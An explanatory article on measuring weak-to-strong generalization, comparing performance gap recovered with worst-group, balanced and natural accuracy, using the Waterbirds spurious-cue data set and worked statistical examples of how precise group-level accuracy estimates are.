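# Worst-group accuracy and average accuracy as measures of weak-to-strong success

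## Weak supervisors, strong students and misleading cues

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's labels. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face with future systems, when people will have to train and check AI that is better at the task than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

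Burns and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train chat assistants. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, to use the paper's example, no human could reliably say whether the program did what the user wanted or was safe to run. People would still give ratings, but some would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The team asked whether supervision of this quality can still bring out everything the stronger model is able to do. In 2023 they had no broadly superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

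### The three models

The experiment needs a task for which the researchers already have the correct answers, and two pretrained models, meaning models already trained on a large body of general data. Fine-tuning then adapts a pretrained model to one task using a much smaller set of labelled examples.

The first model is the weak supervisor. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each data set in half and fine-tuned a small model on the first half, with correct labels. They then ran this model on the second half and used its predictions, called pseudolabels, in place of the correct labels. Each pseudolabel was a probability (say, 80% "yes") rather than a yes or no.

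The second model, the strong student, is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the second half of the data, with the pseudolabels, which nobody has checked, as its targets. The third, the strong ceiling, is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels, and it shows roughly how well that model can do the task with good supervision. The researchers score all three on test examples with correct labels. The student usually scores between the other two, and the standard measure, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the gap between them that the student closes.

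Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language classification data sets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but often by much less than they would have if trained on correct labels.

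A student can outdo its only supervisor, and the proposed explanation is that the supervisor does not have to teach the skill. A model that can write complicated code presumably already has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only have to show the model that this is the question to answer.

The stand-in is imperfect. Its ceiling is a model trained on correct labels, which nobody can supply in the real problem, so researchers can measure weak-to-strong success only on tasks where they don't need it. Burns and colleagues name two further gaps. Their models had seen many human-level answers in pretraining, which may have made the tested knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes are today. Both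 gaps would make the experiments look more encouraging than they should. The second matters for what follows because much depends on which mistakes a student copies.

### Spurious cues and the Waterbirds images

Some mistakes come from a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the label in most of the data but does not determine it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes one in a task where a model must decide whether two sentences contradict each other. In the usual training data, contradictory pairs often contain words like "never" or "nobody" because of how the crowd workers wrote them. A model can score well by looking for those words, but it will then miss contradictions that lack them.

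According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), such cues are likely to appear where weak-to-strong training would be useful. Specialised tasks tend to have few, imperfect labels. Medical data may over-represent certain patients or imaging devices, and driving data may over-represent certain weather conditions. The people training the model often cannot collect a better sample.

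The standard example for studying this is Waterbirds, an artificial data set that Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each bird is labelled as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). The spurious cue is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

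Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being all the examples that share one combination of label and cue. Liu and colleagues list the sizes of the groups in the usual training split:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the background suggests the wrong label. Together they make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, about 5%. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so waterbirds on land are the smaller group, at little more than 1% of the training images.

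Because Sagawa and colleagues chose every background, they know which group each image belongs to. They could also create test images with each bird type equally common on land and on water, so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Researchers who use data they didn't construct usually have neither advantage. Waterbirds is still in regular use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on it and on a version that corrects errors in the original bird labels.

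### How the supervisor's mistakes line up

Suppose a small image model is trained on the Waterbirds training split and then used as the weak supervisor. Training reduces the model's average error over all 4,795 images. The background matches the type of bird in 4,555 of them, so a model that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird is already 95% accurate. To do better, it has to use features of the birds themselves, but only the other 240 images penalize it for relying on the background.

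A large enough network can also deal with those 240 images by memorising them, and this appears to be roughly what happens. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, until it classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. On test images it was 97.3% accurate overall (with the groups weighted as in the training data) but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports the same pattern and identifies the worst group as waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network could memorise much, it scored 93.8% overall and 6.7% on its worst group, which is close to what it would score by ignoring the bird.

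Memorising its training images doesn't help a weak supervisor, because it generates pseudolabels for images it did not train on. The relevant measure is its accuracy on new images of waterbirds in forests.

The extreme case makes the consequence easy to see. Take a supervisor that looks at nothing except the background, and let it label a fresh pool of images with the same make-up as the training split. It gets 240 wrong. For comparison, take a second supervisor that also gets 240 wrong but scatters its mistakes at random over the pool. Simple arithmetic gives the number of wrong pseudolabels in each group:

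| Group | Images | Background-only supervisor | Random mistakes (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 | 175 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0 | 53 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 184 | 9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 3 |

Both supervisors are 95% accurate. A student of the second sees mostly correct labels in every group, so it has a good chance of learning to ignore the mistakes. A student of the first sees 56 waterbirds on land, all pseudolabeled as landbirds, and nothing in its fine-tuning data contradicts the background rule. The first supervisor's errors are systematic in the sense that they follow a rule the student can learn. Actual supervisors fall between the two columns, getting some of the rare images right and making a few ordinary mistakes on the common ones.

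Liu and colleagues point out that pseudolabels can pick up a spurious cue from both the labelled data used to train the supervisor and the unlabelled data it is then applied to. The supervisor learns to rely on the cue from the labelled data, but the number of wrong pseudolabels also depends on how often the cue is misleading in the unlabelled pool. If half the birds in that pool were on the "wrong" background, the same background-only supervisor would mislabel half the pool.

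### Copying the pattern or correcting it

The student can learn the supervisor's rule, including its reliance on the background, or it can use what it learned in pretraining to infer that the labels were meant to be about the birds.

Fine-tuning by itself favours copying, because it rewards the student for matching the pseudolabels. How much a student copies seems to depend on how easy the mistakes are to reproduce. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using simple classifiers that took a language model's internal features as input. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce every error, and it did hardly better than its supervisor. In another version, they flipped some correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student was far more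 accurate than the labels it was trained on.

In a further test that comes closer to a spurious cue, Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest inputs, which tied the errors to one easily visible feature. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. The background of a Waterbirds image looks like the same kind of feature, because it is easy to see and enough on its own to predict the supervisor's answer. This similarity is the main reason to expect students to copy the supervisor's errors.

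The argument that a strong student can correct its supervisor's errors depends on pretraining. More than 4,500 of the pseudolabels in the example above fit two rules equally well, "go by the bird" and "go by the background". Only the 240 wrong ones distinguish the rules, and they fit the background rule. A student that represents the bird much more readily than the background might still learn the bird rule and treat the 240 as noise. Liu and colleagues base their theory on a similar idea, which they illustrate with cows (usually photographed in pastures) and camels (usually in deserts). A strong model that learned about the animals' habitats in pretraining can represent a "typical background" simply and partly separately from the animal, while a weaker model separates the two less well. This is an assumption about what makes a model strong, and an otherwise strong model might not satisfy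 it for a particular cue.

Some experiments also support correction. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the same labels. But those errors came from small language models and were probably messier than "water means waterbird", so the finding may not carry over to a single simple cue. The length of training also matters. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes well before it had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that too much training on weak labels leads the student to overfit them.

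Burns and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that a network fine-tuned on biased labels can give very biased answers while its internal features still represent the intended concept well. A student that copies its supervisor and calls a pelican in a bamboo forest a landbird may therefore have all the information it needs to recognise the pelican, but have learned from the weak labels to give the wrong answer.

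One student can also combine the two options. It might correct the supervisor's scattered mistakes on the many landbirds in forests but still mislabel nearly every waterbird there. Its average accuracy over all the images would rise, as would that of a student that had learned to recognise waterbirds wherever they appear. The usual measure of weak-to-strong success starts from such an average, which raises the question of whether this average is enough to distinguish the two students.

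## What performance gap recovered measures

Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered, or PGR, as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each word stands for that model's test score.

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 76% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 6 of the 10 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6 (many papers would write 60%). PGR is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor and 1 if it equals the ceiling. It can also be negative or exceed 1. A student at 67% has a PGR of −0.3 because it did worse than the model that labelled its data. A student at 82% has a PGR of 1.2 because it did better than the same model trained on correct labels.

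The formula does not specify which kind of score to use. Burns and colleagues used accuracy. EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The two choices can produce different PGRs for the same three models, because a student may rank examples well but put the cut-off between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. Switching from accuracy to error rate does not change the PGR, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, still used the original formula two years later.

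### The first results

Burns and colleagues reported PGR for three kinds of task. It varied widely among them and was highest on the language data sets. The team turned all 22 of these into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, so that guessing would be right half the time. The median PGR across the data sets was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size.

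Results were more mixed on chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best first move. PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could pass 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In the third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never more than 0.2. These results were the weakest, but they are arguably the most relevant because the task is an actual step in training chat assistants.

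All of these figures are for plain fine-tuning on the pseudolabels. On the language tasks, the team also tried adding a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that strengthens the student's confident answers even where they contradict the pseudolabels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. Using a series of intermediate-sized models, each labelling data for the next, improved results in chess, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

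### Agreement with the supervisor

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the fraction of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If agreement were 100%, the two models would have the same accuracy and PGR would be 0. Agreement was high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a student agreed only where the supervisor was right, agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so in these cases the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors.

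On yes-or-no questions, the number of supervisor mistakes the student copied can be calculated from their accuracies and how often they agree. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 70% and the student 76%. If they agree on 90 questions out of 100, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 10. The student has 6 more correct answers than the supervisor, so it must have corrected 8 of the supervisor's mistakes and made 2 new ones. It copied the other 22 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. If they agree on only 74 questions, the student corrected 16 mistakes and made 10 new ones, but its PGR is still 0.6. The numerator of PGR is corrections minus new mistakes, so it depends only on the difference between the two, not on how many there are of each or which questions they fall on. For this reason, one might also want to compute PGR within a single group.

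Copying the supervisor lowers the student's PGR. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should in theory produce perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. With finite data, the drop was smaller but still clear. When Burns and colleagues "cheated" by using the correct test labels to choose when to stop training, PGR on the language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor.

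### When the gap is small or negative

PGR is undefined when the supervisor and the ceiling have the same score, because the denominator is zero. When the supervisor is better than the ceiling, the formula still produces a number, but with the wrong sign.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports a case like this. Its method asks the supervisor several versions of each question and keeps the questions it answers most consistently. In one experiment, the language model Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.894 and the ceiling's was 0.891. The student trained on the filtered labels scored 0.900, better than both, yet the formula would give it a PGR of −2. The student trained on the unfiltered labels scored only 0.866, but its PGR would be +9.3. The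 paper sensibly marks PGR as invalid here and leaves the cells empty.

A small positive gap is more troublesome, because the result looks like an ordinary PGR. With a gap of *g* points, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 1/*g*, or 0.5 if the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling 72. The same error in the ceiling's score changes PGR by roughly PGR/*g*, and in the supervisor's by roughly (1 − PGR)/*g*. A test of 1,000 questions measures an accuracy of around 70% with a standard error of about 1.4 points. An error of that size in the student's score alone changes PGR by only about 0.07 when the gap is 20 points, but by about 0.7 when the gap is 2.

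Guo and Yang report almost the same PGR for two Llama 3 8B students, −2.43 and −2.44, although the first scored 2.4 percentage points below its supervisor and the second 18.5 points below a different supervisor. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the first student's accuracy was 0.092, compared with 0.116 for its supervisor and a ceiling of 0.126. On a test of everyday ethical judgement, the second student's accuracy was 0.605, compared with 0.790 for its supervisor and a ceiling of 0.865.

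### The ceiling is another trained model

The strong ceiling is the result of one training run on correct labels, not an upper limit on accuracy. It depends on the choice of training method, data and stopping point. If poor training had put the ceiling in the first example at 77%, the student at 76% would have a PGR of 0.86. With a better-trained ceiling at 84%, the same student would have a PGR of 0.43.

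In one experiment on the preference task, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. This step also improves a model that then learns from correct labels, so they retrained the ceiling with it too. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and this rise can't come from comparing an improved student with an old ceiling.

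In other papers, the student's training is more elaborate than the ceiling's. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, first fine-tuned a strong model on answers that it and its weak supervisor agreed on, then trained it to prefer its own likely correct solutions to likely wrong ones. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, this student did better than the ceiling, which was the same strong model fine-tuned on correct written solutions. But a ceiling given the same preference training might have scored higher, so it is hard to conclude that the student had recovered everything the strong model could do.

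Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report several PGRs above 100%. In their two-stage method, the student learns from the supervisor's most consistent answers, then relabels the discarded questions and trains again. On GSM8K, this raised their Llama 3 70B student's accuracy from 75.20% with plain fine-tuning to 81.50%, and its PGR from 7.19% to 120.50%. Together, these increases imply that the whole gap is about 5.6 points and the ceiling is about 80.4%. The student therefore beat the ceiling by roughly 1.1 points, or 15 of the 1,319 test questions, which is about one standard error of its accuracy. The improvement over plain fine-tuning looks solid, but I would read the 120.50% as "about equal to the ceiling".

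### The strong model without its supervisor

PGR has no term for how well the strong model would have done without the weak supervisor. In some of the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

There is often a better alternative than no fine-tuning. Someone had to train the supervisor, usually on a small set of trusted labels, and could have given those labels to the strong model directly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, turn this comparison into a measure, the outperforming ratio (OPR):

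$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{excess risk of the strong model trained on the few clean labels}}{\text{excess risk of the student}}$$

Excess risk here is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values, so lower is better. An OPR above 1 means that the student beat the directly trained model. If it is below 1, fine-tuning the strong model on the clean labels would have taken less effort than weak-to-strong training and produced a more accurate model.

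A student can have a respectable PGR and still fail this test. In one set of simulations, Dong and colleagues gave the strong model 100 independent features and the supervisor 200. When the two shared 90 features, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. For this case, with 400 clean labels and a very large unlabelled pool, their formulas give a PGR of 0.55 and an OPR of about 0.74, counting only error from label noise. With only 10 shared features, PGR rises to 0.95 and OPR to about 6.7.

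The overlap matters because the student inherits the supervisor's errors on the features they share. Errors from the supervisor's other features look like random noise to the student and average out over many pseudolabels. There is some evidence for this outside simulations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at 12 pairs of language models on 15 of the original language tasks, and attributes the student's improvement to its having knowledge the supervisor lacks. According to Dong and colleagues, the experiments showed a strong negative correlation between the two models' similarity and the success of the training.

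OPR suits a practical situation, such as a hospital with a few hundred expert labels and many unlabelled scans. It is less useful for the problem Burns and colleagues had in mind, where there may be no clean labels for the hard cases. Like PGR, it has the fault of depending on how well the comparison model was trained.

### Three benchmarks of success

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) consider a student that learns from a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels. The student might beat the mixture, beat the best single supervisor, or match the "clean-label student", which is the same learner given the true target. The clean-label student is a ceiling, unlike the comparison model in OPR, which has only a few clean labels. They show that none of these three results implies another.

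The reason is that the student's error has two parts in their model. One is the error it would make even with correct labels, because its features can't express the target fully. The other is whatever part of the supervisors' error its features can express, and which it therefore learns. It filters out the rest. The mean squared errors below are invented, but they satisfy Li and Cai's conditions:

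| Mixture of supervisors | Best single supervisor | Clean-label student | Student | The student's only success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | Beats its own supervision |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | Beats the best single supervisor |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Matches the clean-label student |

In the second row, the supervisors' errors partly cancel, so the mixture is better than any one of them and the student can't match it. The third row has a single supervisor that is more accurate than the strong model could be even with correct labels. The student learns everything it can and is still worse than its supervisor, yet the formula gives it a PGR of exactly 1. Guo and Yang found the same reversal on HellaSwag.

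Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and all their experiments are simulations. This is enough to support the table, since a few counterexamples can show that one kind of success does not guarantee another. Most weak-to-strong experiments have only one supervisor, in which case the first two benchmarks are the same but still differ from the third.

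### Comparing tasks and model pairs

An alternative to PGR is the weak-to-strong gain, the student's score minus the supervisor's. It isn't divided by the gap, so it stays stable when the gap is small, and it doesn't depend on the ceiling. But it doesn't measure what fraction of the gap the student recovered. A gain of 4 points is 80% of a 5-point gap but only 10% of a 40-point gap.

An image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the difference. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

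| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

The second student is more accurate and gained more, but it achieved a smaller share of the gain it could have made. It is the better choice for anyone who needs an image classifier. The first student did better at what weak-to-strong research tries to measure, which is how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision can elicit, though comparing the gains alone would suggest the opposite.

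PGR also makes it easier to compare different tasks on one scale. Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves PGR unchanged. Correcting accuracy for guessing therefore doesn't affect it, whereas that correction would otherwise matter when some tasks have two possible answers and others have four. Without a common scale like this, Burns and colleagues could hardly have summarised 22 data sets in one curve. Their use of the median also helps, since a single data set with a tiny gap could dominate a mean.

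This advantage exists only when the supervisor or the ceiling changes between comparisons. If two training methods use the same supervisor, strong model and ceiling, and the ceiling is above the supervisor's score, the denominator is the same positive number for both, so the method with the higher average score also has the higher PGR.

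## Worst-group accuracy, balanced averages and group gaps

PGR inherits the strengths and weaknesses of whichever score goes into it. Accuracy over all the test images mostly reflects the common groups. Worst-group accuracy leaves group size out of the calculation and records only how well a model does on the group where it does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid (x, y) \text{ belongs to } g\big)$$

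Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input, *y* is its true label, and *G* is a stated list of groups, such as the four combinations of bird type and background in Waterbirds.

Worst-group accuracy comes from work on group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average loss over all examples, because we may not know how common each group will be once the model is in use. A model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest if all the inputs come from the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the highest accuracy anyone can guarantee without knowing the mixture.

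This guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group. In one experiment in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, the Waterbirds minority groups had a different mix of species at test time than in training, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is the most common measure of robustness to spurious cues, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), and recent papers have kept the definition. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses the formula above, with a true probability for each group. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the lowest fraction of correct answers for any group in a finite set of examples. In practice, everyone computes the second version, which is a slightly pessimistic estimate of the first.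 Both versions require group annotations for the test examples but not for the training examples. A group can even be missing from the training data, a case that Surner and colleagues include.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse with it

The accuracies below are invented. The shares are those of the Waterbirds training split.

| | Share of images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.95% | 98% | 85% |
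| Waterbirds on water | 22.04% | 94% | 82% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.84% | 80% | 70% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.17% | 60% | 55% |
| **Natural average** | | 96.0% | 83.4% |
| **Balanced average** | | 83.0% | 73.0% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 60% | 55% |
| **Group gap (best minus worst)** | | 38 points | 30 points |

The natural average weights each group by its share of the original data, and the balanced average gives each of the four groups a weight of one quarter. If Model A improved by 10 points on waterbirds on land, its natural average would rise by about 0.1 points, its balanced average by 2.5 and its worst-group accuracy by 10.

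Papers often call both the natural average and the balanced average "average accuracy". Sagawa and colleagues report the natural average. Their test set has extra images from the rare combinations, so they measure accuracy in each group and weight the results by each group's share of the training data. Liu and colleagues report the balanced average, because their test set has the same number of images in every group. Model A would therefore have an average accuracy of 96% in one paper and 83% in the other. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by defining average, worst-group and group-balanced accuracy separately.

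In a balanced average, gains in one group can offset losses in another. The same is true of bias-conflicting accuracy, a measure listed in *The Clever Hans Mirage* that covers only the groups where the cue misleads. With equal weights, Model A would score 70% on that measure, 10 points above its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

The group gap is the difference between two groups' accuracies (or risks) for one model. The table uses the best and worst groups, but a paper may compare any two, so it has to name them. Model B has a smaller gap than Model A but is less accurate on every group. Its gap is smaller mainly because its accuracy on landbirds on land is 13 points lower. If a paper reported only the gap, a student that lost accuracy in this way would look fairer than its supervisor.

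In Liu and colleagues' theory, skew in the supervisor's training data can harm the student without creating a gap between groups. They define the gap as the absolute difference between the student's excess risk on the majority and on the minority. If the supervisor and student represent the group feature in unrelated ways and the unlabelled pool is balanced, the student's expected risk is the same for both groups however skewed the supervisor's data were, but the skew raises that risk by an equal amount in each group.

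The gap helps explain a low score. A worst-group accuracy of 60% with a gap of 2 points suggests that the whole task is hard for the model, while a gap of 38 points suggests that the problem lies in particular groups. The gap doesn't identify the cause, and the choice of groups can point to the wrong one. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as cues for disease, and that men and women had them at different rates. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the difference in performance between the sexes disappeared.

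### How precise a group's accuracy is

A worst-group result rests on the images of a single group. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the test set has *n* independent images from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Liu and colleagues' balanced test sets have 451 images per group for Waterbirds and 198 for a data set of faces. At an accuracy of 70%, the intervals are about ±4.2 and ±6.4 points. In some experiments they set aside a fifth of these images for validation, which widens the intervals to about ±4.7 and ±7.1.

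Without balancing, the uncertainty would be much larger. If the 1,804-image Waterbirds test set had the groups in their natural proportions, it would contain about 21 images of waterbirds on land, and the interval for accuracy on that group would be roughly ±20 points.

The averages are more precise than worst-group accuracy or the gap because they use every image. With 451 images per group, the 95% interval for Model A is about ±1.1 points for the natural average and ±1.6 for the balanced average, compared with ±4.5 for accuracy on its worst group. The gap has the widest interval, ±4.7, because it combines the sampling errors of two groups. Sagawa and colleagues reported a similar contrast for an ordinarily trained network, with a standard error of 0.2 points for average accuracy and 1.9 for worst-group accuracy.

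Weak-to-strong experiments compare models, and the models' individual intervals can mislead about the difference between them. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of a group's 451 images right and its student 76%. Because both models are tested on the same images, the uncertainty in the 6-point gain depends on how often exactly one of them is right. The gain's interval is about ±2.9 points if that happens on 10% of the images, and about ±4.7 if it happens on 26%. The two models' separate intervals overlap, but the gain is distinguishable from zero in both cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also warns that overlap between two methods' intervals is not a test of their difference. A paired comparison is simple only when both models have the same worst group. If they don't, the difference in worst-group accuracy compares the models on different images.

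### Why the lowest estimate tends to be too low

Sampling error makes any one group's measured accuracy too high about as often as too low, but the lowest measured accuracy across groups tends to be too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on all four groups. The lowest measured accuracy will be at least 70% only if all four estimates are, and the chance of that is about one in 16.

If the four errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large, the lowest of them is on average 1.03 standard errors below zero. A true worst-group accuracy of 70% would then be measured at about 67.8% on average with 451 images per group, and at about 66.6% with 198. The shortfall is 0.56 standard errors for two groups, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16, so a benchmark with many groups tends to produce lower scores even if the model is equally accurate on every group.

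Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) raise this point about their own benchmark in *Stylized Meta-Album*, which can combine 20 kinds of object with 20 visual styles to make 400 groups. They estimate the expected shortfall as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations for *m* groups. This is an approximation for large *m*, and it is much too high for the small numbers of groups typical of spurious-cue experiments. For four groups it gives 1.67, while the exact value for normal errors is 1.03.

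The bias depends on the groups having similar accuracies. Model A is 20 points worse on waterbirds on land than on any other group, so with 451 images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will almost always be for that group and the bias is negligible. If Model A supervises a student that overcomes the background cue and reaches 90% on every group, the true gain in worst-group accuracy is 30 points, but the expected measured gain is about 28.5, because only the student's score has a noticeable downward bias. The measure therefore slightly understates weak-to-strong gains for the students that even out their errors best.

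The usual 95% interval is also unreliable for the worst group, because it is meant for a group that researchers named in advance. If four groups have the same true accuracy, this interval, placed around the lowest result, will contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

### Getting a better estimate

Adding test images from the rare groups reduces both the random error and the bias. The bias shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so halving either takes four times as many images. Sagawa and colleagues had created extra examples for Waterbirds but could not do so for their sentence-pair data, so they moved sentence pairs out of the training set. They used 50% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, whereas the standard split keeps about 90% for training.

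Synthetic test data is another possible way to estimate subgroup accuracy. In experiments in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), estimates from generated examples had a smaller worst-case error for subgroups than estimates from the real test data. But a generator also has to learn what a rare group looks like from data, and if it has learned the spurious cue too, its examples may be a poor test of whether another model has learned it.

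Where more data isn't available, researchers can at least report an interval for every group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, computes its intervals by resampling the test set 5,000 times. Its smallest group had 42 members. At an accuracy of 70%, a group of that size would have an interval of about ±14 points, so ranking methods by their results on it would be unreliable. These intervals leave out the variation from retraining a model, which can only be measured with several training runs. In the Waterbirds example, researchers can be 95% confident that all four intervals hold at once if they widen them from 1.96 to about 2.5 standard errors, or from ±4.2 to ±5.4 points.

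Intervals can also change which group deserves attention. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares the lowest measured accuracy with the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound, where each bound is 1.64 standard errors from the estimate. If one group has 642 images and 66% accuracy, and another has 42 images and 70% accuracy, the larger group has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest upper bound, 69%. This is fairly good evidence that the model's accuracy on that group is below 70%. The smaller group has the lowest lower bound, 58%, so the model could be considerably worse on that group, but there are too few images to tell.

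To remove the downward bias, researchers can choose the worst group with one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen group. If that group isn't the true worst, the estimate will tend to be slightly too high as a measure of worst-group accuracy. Splitting 451 images in half also widens the interval to about ±6 points, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results can recover some of the lost precision. If both halves have the same worst group, the average is that group's accuracy over all 451 images. If they have different worst groups, the test set is probably too small to establish which group is worst.

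Naming the group in advance, from earlier experience, avoids the selection problem without using up any data. But the result only measures accuracy on the named group, such as waterbirds on land, and accuracy on another group may be lower. When Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups too much extra weight in group DRO, accuracy rose on waterbirds on land but fell on larger groups such as landbirds on land.

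Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging accuracy over the few worst groups. They used this average to choose between trained models, selecting the one with the highest average over its three worst validation groups, and then measured ordinary worst-group accuracy on the test set. With 64 groups, this gave higher test worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group on five of six data sets. The improvement was from 84.2% to 94.2% on their bird images and smaller on the others. The results with 16 groups were mixed. As a reported score, such an average is steadier than worst-group accuracy, but it lacks the guarantee that motivated worst-group accuracy.

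Worst-group accuracy over several training runs also depends on whether one takes the minimum over groups before or after averaging the runs. Suppose one run scores 60% on landbirds on water and 80% on waterbirds on land, a second run scores the reverse, and the other two groups are always higher. The worst-group accuracy is 60% in each run, so its average is 60%. Averaging each group over the runs before taking the minimum gives 70%. The 60% figure describes the model that a user would get from a single run. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* takes the minimum within each run before averaging, and notes that the result differs from the worst of the group means in its tables. Many papers don't specify the order, and readers can't reliably work it out from a table of means.

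### Wrong group annotations

These measures assume that each test image is in the right group. That assumption is safe for Waterbirds, where the researchers chose the backgrounds, but in other datasets a person or another model often has to judge whether the cue is present.

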